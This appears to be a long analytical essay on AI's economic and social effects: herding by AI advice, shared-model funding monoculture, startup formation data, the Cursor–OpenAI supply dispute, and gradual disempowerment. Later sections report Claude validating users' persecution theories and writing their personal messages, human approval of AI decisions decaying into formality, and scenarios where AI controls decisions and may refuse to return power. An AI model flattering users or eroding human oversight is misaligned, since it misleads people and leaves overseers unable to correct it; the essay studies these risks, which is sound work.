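A well-calibrated AI, whose 40% predictions come true 40% of the time, would tell the third cook to stay away. That is good advice for her, but if every cook follows such advice, nobody finds out about the district.

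An operator could easily make its agents bolder by telling one in 20 to act on its own evidence and ignore what everyone else has done. But the operator bears the losses from failures, while its competitors learn from them for free. A chain with 100 restaurants has more reason to try this than the owner of a single restaurant, because it can use the lesson in the other 99. A government could also subsidise such trials.

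Agents could avoid herding without making bold bets if they published their evidence. Each agent could then see how much evidence supported each option, and later agents would keep adding to the total. But rival businesses rarely have a reason to share what they know. And if the agents all rely on copies of the same model with the same data, the copies have no private evidence to reveal, either by publishing it or by making bold bets.

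AI could lead to more risk-taking. A cook who might lose her home if her restaurant fails may sensibly refuse a bet that is good on average. A company with 1,000 AI-run restaurants could treat the failures as a predictable business expense.

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) tested 30 language models and found that some avoided risk while others sought it. Training models to be helpful, harmless and honest made them more cautious, and too much of this training made their investment forecasts so cautious that a company following them would have invested far too little. Models can also take too much risk. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee and colleagues (2025) had models play a slot machine on which players lose money on average. The models went bankrupt more often when they could choose how much to bet.

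These results suggest that developers can change how much risk a model takes, perhaps without intending to. But a slot machine has fixed odds, so it is a poor test of how a model would act under Knightian uncertainty.

Scoring methods for AI businesses could also encourage gambling. Vending-Bench 2 ranks models by their average balance over five runs. A model that went bankrupt four times and made $60,000 once would average $12,000 and beat Claude Opus 5. Andon Labs also offers a geometric mean, which is zero if any run ends with a balance of zero. A company running thousands of small shops might prefer the simple average, but someone with only one shop should probably look at the geometric mean.

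### Fifty funders and one model

A company with 1,000 restaurants can treat failures as a steady cost only if they don't all happen together. If the same model chose every location and menu, one mistake could affect all 1,000. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, they can make the same mistakes at the same time, and these correlated errors can also keep good ideas from getting any funding.

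Suppose each of 50 independent funders has a 5% chance of backing an odd but good idea. The chance that all 50 turn it down is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the idea has about a 92% chance of being funded. If all 50 follow one model with the same 5% chance of recommending it, the chance of funding is only 5%. With several independent models, the chance is somewhere in between.

| Independent judgements | Chance that somebody funds the idea |
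|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

If 100 such ideas came along, the 50 funders would award about 250 grants whether or not they shared a model, so sharing one wouldn't save any money. Independent funders would spread the grants over about 92 ideas, while funders sharing a model would give them all to about five ideas, with 50 grants for each.

The example assumes that every funder sees every idea and that one backer is enough. If an idea needed ten backers, as a very expensive project might, the chance that at least ten of 50 independent funders would support it is less than one in 5,000, and the shared model would be much better. Funders who could see one another's grants might also avoid paying for the same five ideas 50 times.

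The assumption that people judge independently is probably the least realistic. Investors talk to each other and follow each other's deals, so 50 of them might make only ten separate judgements. The chance of funding would then be 40% before anyone used AI. A shared model ten times as good at recognising odd ideas would have a 50% chance of backing each one, which is better than 40% but still well below 92%.

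Independent funders who can't tell odd good ideas from odd bad ones will together fund nearly all of both. Spreading money among them is worthwhile only if the occasional success is valuable enough to pay for many failures. This is more likely when others can copy the success and the failures are small.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models a similar problem in hiring. Firms compete for the same applicants and can rank them either with their own recruiters or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's recruiters, so each firm does better by using it. But when all the firms use it, they can hire worse employees overall than if none did. Once a rival has hired a firm's first choice, an independent ranking of the remaining applicants can be more useful than the shared one.

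Using models from different companies might help, but probably less than the table suggests, because such models gave similar answers in the creativity tests. Funders could also set aside some money for a lottery among ideas the model rejected. Each draw would be independent, so if 50 funders each gave the odd idea a 5% chance, at least one would again back it about 92% of the time. But a funder that did this alone would, like the overconfident cook, pay for all its failures, while its competitors could copy anything that worked.

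## Whether new firms still form and displace old ones

Funding an unusual idea often means funding a firm that doesn't exist yet. AI makes such firms cheaper to start, which helps them compete with established firms. But it also makes them dependent on a small number of AI suppliers, which could give those suppliers great power over them.

### Lower costs and powerful suppliers

Suppose the cook wants to sell software that helps small kitchens plan their orders. She would once have needed a programmer, a designer and someone to answer customers' questions, and would have spent perhaps $200,000 before her first sale. If AI can do this work for $20,000, an idea that would bring in only $60,000 becomes worth trying, and she may not need an investor. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) calls firms "AI-enabled" if they use AI to do existing work more cheaply. It calls them "AI-native"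 if their product depends on AI, as an automated design tool does.

But few companies can supply leading AI models, because building one costs a great deal before it brings in any revenue. According to a TechCrunch report cited in Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity.

If only one company could supply the cook, it could charge her nearly all of the $180,000 she saves. If two equally good suppliers competed, each would have a reason to undercut the other until the price was close to the cost of serving her. A supplier could also refuse to serve her, or notice that kitchens want this software and sell its own version.

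### US business applications

The US Census Bureau counts applications for the tax number that a business needs before it can employ anyone. According to its *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*, the bureau counted 501,609 applications in October 2026, after seasonal adjustment, 6% fewer than in September. It expects about one in 18 of them (27,867) to lead to businesses with employees within four quarters.

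Trading Center's *Nuove imprese negli Stati Uniti, domande in calo del 6% a ottobre* adds that only 34,131 of October's applicants gave a date for paying their first wages. The other businesses may still survive, since a consultant, for example, can earn a living for years without hiring anyone.

Monthly business applications were already high before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because they had surged after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The sectors listed in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) add up to about 419,000 applications in October 2022 and 478,000 in March 2026. AI could therefore explain some of the growth since 2022, but not most of the current level.

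Gallacher compares this growth with an index of how much each sector's work overlaps with what AI can do.

| Sector | AI exposure | Change in applications, October 2022 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | +6.7% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 1.71 | +45.8% |
| Information | 1.11 | +38.3% |
| Retail | −0.05 | +10.4% |
| Construction | −1.10 | +7.1% |
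| Hotels and restaurants | −1.12 | +14.3% |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | −2.00 | −17.0% |

Across all 19 sectors, one more point of exposure went with about 15 percentage points more growth. Finance, the most exposed sector, is an exception because it barely grew. When Gallacher divided the economy into 83 narrower industries, the relationship nearly disappeared unless larger industries were given more weight.

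The timing is some evidence that AI contributed to the gap between more and less exposed sectors. The gap appeared in early 2023, faded for about a year, and has grown since spring 2024, as AI became more useful. But in the narrower data, exposed industries also did well during the pandemic, probably because much of their work was easy to do from home. Gallacher accepts that other trends could explain the later gap too.

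Total business applications have surged since 2024, but applications from businesses that plan to pay wages have declined. Gallacher suggests that AI may be encouraging one-person businesses. But in surveys reported in *2026 New Business Formation* by Gusto, a payroll company that sells to small firms, new owners who didn't plan to hire mostly blamed weak demand and costs, and ranked AI low among their reasons.

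### Attempts to isolate AI's effect

Bena and colleagues measured exposure to AI by what people asked Claude to do in December 2024. They compared industries that rely heavily on those tasks with industries that don't, before and after the release of generative AI tools in late 2022. Startup formation was 20% higher in the more exposed industries. The new firms had about 25% fewer employees each, but there were enough of them that total employment in new firms rose by 7%. Many of them formed in places with little venture capital.

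A comparison like this doesn't measure how many extra firms AI created. If two industries would each have had 100 startups, and nine founders switch from the less exposed industry to the more exposed one, the counts become 91 and 109. The gap is about 20%, but the total is still 200. The effect also became statistically significant in the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was at most four months old. Some founders may have moved that quickly, but an effect this early may partly reflect something other than AI.

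*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) uses Chinese company registrations up to the end of 2024 and compares small areas that had more AI expertise beforehand with those that had less. It attributes 6% of all new firms in the country to generative AI. Small firms account for the whole increase, and the effect was strongest among first-time entrepreneurs. Fewer large firms started. Gusto's *A gender gap is emerging at the frontier of AI-enabled entrepreneurship* (2026) estimates that about 174,000 of the more than five million US businesses started in 2025, or around 3%, would very likely not exist without AI. The two estimates come from very different methods and neither is precise, but both suggest that AI has so far increased the number of new firms only modestly.

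### More software and no more users

If AI makes it easier to start things, the results should appear first in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Some used autocomplete, which suggests code as they type. Others also used agents that worked alongside them, or agents that could complete a task alone. The table shows the estimated combined effect of all three kinds of tool at each stage of production.

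| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The first number is partly due to agents writing wordier code, but that can't explain the drop from commits to releases. Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because somebody has to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide that the product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so if code becomes 10% cheaper relative to reviewing it, a team uses only about 2.5% more code for each hour of review. Without more reviewers, much of the extra code is of little use.

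The developers chose when to start using AI, and may have started just as they were getting busier. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who started using Docker, a popular tool for packaging software that doesn't use AI. Their commits jumped at first and then settled about 23% higher, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside a developer. Being busier might therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it. The estimate of 0.25 is less reliable, because it comes from a deliberately simple model fitted only to the autocomplete results.

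The extra releases have reached the app stores. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, though this growth began in 2024, before coding agents were widely available. Yet people didn't use new software more. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the total was flat or falling in every store they could measure.

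The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months also rose, from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people are finding apps that suit them better. That conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while this share rose as reported, the number with at least ten ratings would still grow from 8,400 to 11,200. Most of the additional apps would have found almost no users, but a few thousand more would have found a small audience.

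It is also unclear whether the unused apps are bad or people just haven't found them. Search rankings and people's attention don't expand when the number of apps doubles. If people haven't found the apps, better AI for writing software would mostly increase the competition for attention, and a newcomer might save money on programmers only to spend it on advertising. Books are a more encouraging example. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel which found that new releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025. The average quality of new books fell, but readers still gained from many books that each had a small audience.

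### Whether old firms are giving way

Creative destruction also requires new firms to take business from old ones, and there is much less evidence of this than of entry. *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?* found that more firms started in exposed US industries after ChatGPT's release, but firms closed at the same rate as before. But its data end in the third quarter of 2023, and few established firms would go out of business within ten months of a new competitor's arrival.

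Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present and vote on new products. The number of people launching alone rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, but teams still dominated the top of the rankings. AI may let people launch without a co-founder, though a co-founder may still help make the product good. Popularity on Product Hunt is only a rough guide to commercial success.

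Existing startups show more signs of change. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that startups whose work was more exposed to AI cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior roles, but became more productive and grew faster. Jobs at new firms made up for the total number lost. But about half of the people who lost their jobs were unemployed for up to six months, and many of those who found work earned less, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*.

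Established companies could leave an opening for newcomers if they adopt AI slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a Census Bureau survey. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

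But the share of companies in McKinsey's survey that reported any effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Agents may not be saving companies much yet, or competition may be forcing companies to pass the savings on to customers, which would benefit customers without raising profits. Neither explanation suggests that big companies have already used AI to make themselves safe from new competitors.

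### Many small firms and a few very large investors

Gupta and colleagues found that venture capital shifted towards smaller and more frequent investments, which helped more firms to start. When founders need less money, an investor can fund more of them. But the companies that supply AI raise far larger sums. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion.

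The established technology companies are investing even more. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of this money pays for the data centres that smaller firms rent their AI from. Counting new firms would not show that they depend on these few suppliers.

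Open-weight models limit what those suppliers can charge, because anyone can download one and run it on their own or rented computers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A supplier that doubled its prices would therefore lose any customer who could manage with slightly older technology.

How much protection this gives depends on the customer. A four-month lag doesn't matter to a café that needs help with its accounts. But if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest measurements suggest, a model four months behind can handle tasks less than half as long. A firm competing to sell the most capable coding agent may not be able to accept that lag. It would also need to buy or rent the compute.

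### Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor, an AI coding tool, illustrates both effects. Its maker, Anysphere, was one of OpenAI's first customers and about four years later was worth $60 billion. It did this without depending on a single AI supplier, since its users could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

In April 2026, Cursor partnered with SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that the deal let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August.

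Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models in the meantime. A clause in their contract let OpenAI cancel if Cursor changed owners. OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

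Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business" and that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports. Anthropic promptly said that it would provide more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Competition is supposed to limit a supplier's power in this way, because when one company withdraws, another wants its customers.

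Users could also have kept some access by paying OpenAI directly, but this wouldn't have worked with several of Cursor's features, including autocomplete and background agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. OpenAI recommended installing its own coding agent, Codex, inside Cursor. People would then have typed in Cursor's window but bought the AI from OpenAI. OpenAI therefore competed with Cursor as well as supplying it. This is some reason to doubt that trust was OpenAI's only motive, though it isn't evidence of another one.

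OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline arrived instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor "Grok Build". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement has stronger protections for how customers use OpenAI's models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. OpenAI hasn't fully explained why it changed its mind. TechCrunch guessed that it wanted the revenue before going public, or that SpaceX hoped to rent it data-centre capacity.

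The case is reassuring when a supplier handles 5% of a customer's traffic. It would be more worrying at 90%, and many small firms build everything on one model. Cursor had a custom contract, 11 weeks' notice and an owner with its own models. The cook's kitchen-software business would have none of these, so she would probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms and could lose customers while she rebuilt her product around another model.

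The purchase is arguably more important than the threatened cutoff. Cursor was the kind of new firm Schumpeter had in mind, and it became a serious competitor before a company that develops AI models bought it. Its founders did very well from the sale, and Grok Build says it will keep offering models from other companies. But a company with an interest in promoting its own models now decides which ones to offer.

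### When AI can do the founder's job too

Most of these data describe people using fairly weak AI. The Chinese registrations and the detailed company records that Bena and colleagues used both end in 2024, before agents could do much coding alone. The data from Gallacher and from Demirer and colleagues continue into 2026, but they mostly cover tools that somebody has to supervise.

In all of these studies, the founder supplies something that AI can't. Bena and colleagues found that founders in exposed industries had often worked in the occupations most exposed to AI, so they could combine their own expertise with the new tools. Demirer and colleagues found that people still controlled the steps between writing code and releasing it. As long as people supply something AI can't, better AI makes them more productive and may lead more of them to start a firm.

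Much stronger AI could have the opposite effect. If AI could also test the cook's software, improve it and decide when to release it, she could launch it in an afternoon. But a kitchen could then ask its own agent for the same program and pay her nothing. She would need some other advantage, such as customers who trust her, information nobody else has or a lease on a good site.

The number of new firms might therefore rise for some years and then fall, as wages do in Korinek and Suh's faster scenarios. This is only a guess. Growth in business applications up to 2026 can't rule it out, because applications would grow at first in this scenario too. But the number of new firms might not fall if cheap AI lets firms keep finding new things that people want faster than anyone can copy the old ones.

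Firm counts would also become less informative. The Census Bureau's monthly total of business applications doesn't distinguish between a restaurant whose owner makes the decisions and one whose owner only signs the application. It would help to know how many young firms could survive losing their main AI supplier. Cursor could probably have managed without OpenAI, but losing Anthropic, whose models handled a large share of its usage, would have been much harder.

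## How control passes from people to AI without a takeover

A restaurant owner can lose control of her business without anyone taking it from her. Through years of sensible decisions, she may let software handle the ordering, then the menu, then the hiring, until she only signs the forms. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a whole society could lose control in much the same way. They call this gradual disempowerment because AI would replace people in many small steps across the economy, the state and culture.

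### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and states, currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so for two reasons. One is explicit control, people's deliberate steering of institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment: institutions serve people because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
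3. If AI replaces human work and thinking, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people may be so disempowered that they can't even keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues would consider this an existential catastrophe.

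Implicit alignment is easy to overlook. A mining company that needs 2,000 miners in a remote valley might keep the road open and pay for a school and a clinic, even if its directors care only about copper. If machines take over the mining, the directors can let the school close without becoming any more callous. Nobody in the valley had to campaign for the school, so residents may never have realised that it depended on the company's need for miners.

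Much explicit control depends on the same need. Strikes and boycotts, for example, have little effect on a company that doesn't need the people taking part. Voting depends on it less directly. A retired person's vote counts as much as a miner's, but an election changes something only if officials, police and soldiers carry out the result. Governments have always needed many people in these jobs, and people can refuse an order they think is wrong. Governments have also needed people's taxes.

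Pensioners are a possible counterexample to the third claim. Most of them do no paid work, yet in many rich countries they live fairly well, and governments are afraid to cut their pensions. This suggests votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who pay for them, are often related to them and expect to grow old themselves. No electorate has ever consisted almost entirely of people whose work nobody needs, so it is hard to know how well votes alone would protect them.

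The fourth claim relies only on problems that already exist. If a news site earns more from making readers angry than from informing them, an editor might still hold back out of embarrassment. Software that chooses headlines by the number of clicks lacks that restraint, and it can try thousands of versions a day. The software is doing what its operator asked, although this example doesn't settle whether the whole argument needs AI systems that disobey their operators.

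### Four reasons to hand over more

Kulveit and colleagues describe four incentives to adopt AI. The most familiar is competitive pressure, since a company that refuses to use cheaper or better AI will lose business to one that does. AI is also easier to scale up than a workforce. A company has to find and train people to double its staff, but it can double its AI by renting more compute, so AI may do most of the new work even if nobody loses a job.

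They also point out that laws and professional rules change slowly, so AI can do a job for years before anyone settles who is responsible for its mistakes.

Their fourth incentive, anticipatory disinvestment, is more unusual because it can make a forecast come true. A 19-year-old who expects AI to be settling insurance claims in five years has little reason to train as a claims adjuster. Employers who expect the same stop offering training. Five years later there are few young adjusters, and insurers have to rely on AI even if it is worse than everyone expected.

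### One insurer over several years

A hypothetical home insurer has 40 adjusters, who settle 2,000 claims a week. Each adjuster handles 50 claims in a 35-hour week, an average of 42 minutes per claim.

At first, AI only advises the insurer's adjusters. It reads the photographs and invoices and suggests a payment, which the adjusters ignore when they know better. One adjuster, for example, knows that the old houses by the river look dry after a flood but start to rot a month later. The insurer is probably better run than before, and this arrangement could last as long as the adjusters' knowledge improves on the software's suggestions.

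But the adjusters accept most of the suggestions, so the company makes the suggested payment the default, and an adjuster now has to write a reason to change it. The company cuts its adjusters to ten and lowers its premiums, which doubles its business to 4,000 claims a week. Each adjuster approves 400 a week and has about five minutes per claim. A few years later, four adjusters approve 8,000 claims a week, with about one minute per claim. They can't read the file in that time, so their approval has become a formality. The company can still truthfully tell its customers that a person approves every claim.

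Programmers have already handed over some control. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of its requests for permission. In auto mode, another AI model does much of the approving. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but people who approve requests all day may well stop reading them.

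People can stop approving an AI's every action and still keep control of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the coding agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This works if they still understand what the agent is doing and have time to watch it. Time is short at Anthropic, where human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

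### Losing the skill to refuse

The four remaining adjusters could in principle reject any payment. But to do that well, they need to know what a fair payment looks like, and they may forget if they rarely work one out.

Something like this may have happened to doctors in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. When working without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were very experienced, and the study covered only about three months before and three months after. The examinations weren't randomly assigned, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

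Beginners may never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things learned more than people who had it write the code. A quiz on the same day is weak evidence about anyone's skills five years later. But the insurer's next recruits would have only a minute to approve each claim, so they would have little opportunity to ask for explanations.

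### When careful rivals fall behind

A rival insurer has kept its 42-minute reviews. Suppose each review costs $30, the software is wrong about one claim in 50, and each mistake costs the insurer $1,000. Even if the reviews caught every mistake, they would save an average of $20 per claim, leaving the careful insurer $10 worse off per claim. It has to charge more or earn less, and it gradually loses customers to the company that stopped checking.

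The careful insurer would have the advantage if a mistake cost $2,000, because reviews would then save $40 per claim. A government could raise the cost of mistakes to that level by making insurers compensate people whose claims they wrongly refuse. But if the software improves until it is wrong about only one claim in 500, reviews save just $4 per claim, even if each mistake still costs $2,000. Dropping the reviews then looks like the right decision, and for any single claim it may be. But the calculation leaves out the value of having people who would notice if the software got worse or could take over if it failed, which is worth almost nothing to the insurer in an ordinary week.

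The process could stop well before that point. The four adjusters could spend their week on 200 claims chosen at random, giving each one the full 42 minutes, instead of glancing at all 8,000. If the software was wrong about one claim in 50, they would find about four mistakes a week, enough to notice if it suddenly got much worse. They would also keep their skills, especially if they worked out each payment before seeing the software's suggestion. This would cost no more in wages than glancing at every claim. But it wouldn't correct mistakes in the other 7,800 claims, and it would work only if managers were willing to act on what the adjusters found.

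A law could also require every insurer to keep some careful reviews, so that none would lose customers to a less careful domestic competitor. Foreign competitors might still undercut them, and people would have to want the law, pass it and enforce it.

### How losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues' fifth claim is a reason to doubt that such a law would be passed in time, because the people who would normally use the state to restrain companies may be losing influence over the state as well.

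Suppose most insurers no longer have people check claims, and many customers want human review back. The insurers have money for lobbying, and their AI can produce detailed objections to a draft law requiring human review faster than officials can read them. So officials use AI to summarise the objections and suggest amendments. They also worry that a strict law would drive investment to countries without one. If they pass a weak law, insurers can replace more people and have more money for the next lobbying campaign.

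Culture affects whether people want the law at all. Until now, people have had to make, understand and pass on every song, joke and political idea, so those that nobody liked or understood tended to die out. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of this work and to become a companion and news source for many people. Companies would pay for whatever held people's attention. If customers mostly heard about insurance from AI systems that treated automated decisions as normal, fewer might think of asking for a human adjuster. Those who did would also find it harder to persuade other people, because they would have to compete with AI for those people's attention.

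Losing economic power has sometimes led people to gain influence over the state. When industrialisation gave factory owners enormous power, workers formed unions and parties that won shorter hours and safer factories. But the unions got much of their power from being able to stop production, which they couldn't do if the factories didn't need workers.

Feedback of this kind doesn't have to run out of control either. As a rough illustration, suppose that people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, on some scale, and that every loss causes a further loss 40% as large somewhere else. The further losses are 4 points, then 1.6, then 0.64 and so on. The total comes to:

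10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

That is much worse than 10, but the decline levels off. If every loss caused another at least as large, the decline would continue until people had no influence left. The argument for complete disempowerment therefore depends on how strong these connections are and whether anything interrupts them. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think the connections exist, but don't estimate how strong they are.

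### Measuring who can decide

Estimating it would first require a way to measure influence. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), two researchers at the American policy institute RAND, have proposed one for decisions that people make in groups. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision.

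The model is about decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if the whole group chooses what the coalition's members want whenever they all agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. For example, if a five-person town committee awards grants to new businesses by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are ten such coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people. They identify three ways AI can reduce human agency, and the committee can illustrate all three.

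One is disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in the decision. If the town replaces the committee with a single official and some software, the number of people needed to award a grant falls from three to one.

Control can also pass through AI enfranchisement, where AI systems become members of the deciding group. If the town adds four AI members to the original five people, a majority is five votes out of nine. There are now 126 minimal coalitions of five members, and only one consists entirely of people. If the four AI members are copies of the same model and always vote together, they need only one person's vote to win, and the people can outvote them only by being unanimous.

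The remaining mechanism is agenda control. Suppose the committee still has five people, but AI reads 200 applications and passes on the best three. The people have all the votes, yet no coalition of them can fund any of the other 197. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people wouldn't know what the AI had excluded. If the cook's plan to sell dinner to night nurses was among the 197, the committee would never get to disagree with the software about it. The change also wouldn't show up in a record of who voted. To detect it, someone would have to keep the rejected applications and occasionally read a few.

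Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how long they have to decide, and whether the AI's authority covers one task or many. He gives more weight to trends than to any single figure, because each act of delegation may make sense on its own.

A falling override rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the insurer's adjusters used to correct 1% of payments, because the software got 2% wrong and they caught half of its mistakes. If they now correct only 0.1%, the software may have improved until it gets just 0.2% wrong, or it may still get 2% wrong while the adjusters catch only one mistake in 20. The insurer could find out which by adding some claims with deliberate errors and counting how many the adjusters notice.

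In the model's end state, there is only one minimal coalition, and it is decisive for every choice. A country with an all-powerful human dictator would fit this description, so it matters who is in the coalition. Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to recover from such a state if AI were in charge. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be difficult and expensive.

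These reasons are plausible, but they are claims about AI and institutions, and the coalitions alone don't prove them. Human dictators do lose power, often because soldiers stop obeying or workers stop working. This is another example of implicit alignment, but an AI system with all the decisive votes might not need human soldiers or workers. If people still ran the power stations and data centres, however, they could probably take back control even from a system that formally held every vote.

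### Handing over personal judgements

People can also give up control over personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The paper shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study used AI classifiers to rate each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

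| Severe potential for | Approximate rate | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 770 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 480 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 170 |

Milder forms were far more common, occurring in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. In some of the severe cases, Claude enthusiastically agreed with a user's theory that people were persecuting them. In others, it told users what to think of their partners or wrote complete messages for them to send. The rates were highest in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

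Users were mostly not tricked into this. Many asked Claude to judge for them, and users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. When a user appeared to have acted on Claude's judgement or words, ratings were lower than usual, and some users regretted sending messages that didn't sound like them. But people who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. Training models only on immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' fourth claim.

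The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely includes what the user did next. The classifiers also had to make subjective judgments, such as whether a value was really the user's own. Among conversations that users had rated, those with the potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine why, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. All the conversations were with one company's chatbot.

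The study is good evidence that some people want AI to make personal judgements for them and are pleased when it does. It can't show whether they are losing the ability to judge for themselves. Even if every severe case were real, someone who sent an apology in Claude's words might still be able to write the next one herself. Finding out would require following the same people for years, including when they don't have a chatbot.

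### Who leads the work at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how much of its own work it delegates to AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

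In August 2026, Claude led 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no area measured was at AL5. OpenAI makes a similar but less precise claim about its "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction.

Anthropic rated itself, using its own models to assess Slack messages and other internal records. If the models overestimate how much of a task Claude did, the index will be too high. A constant bias is unlikely to explain such a large increase in six months, but employees may have changed how they record their work with Claude.

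A person still supervises at AL4, so the 26% corresponds roughly to the stage where the insurer's AI decides and its adjusters approve. The index doesn't measure how long supervisors spend on the work, how often they reject it or whether they could do it themselves, so a supervisor who spends a morning examining Claude's experiment and one who skims the summary can both be working at AL4.

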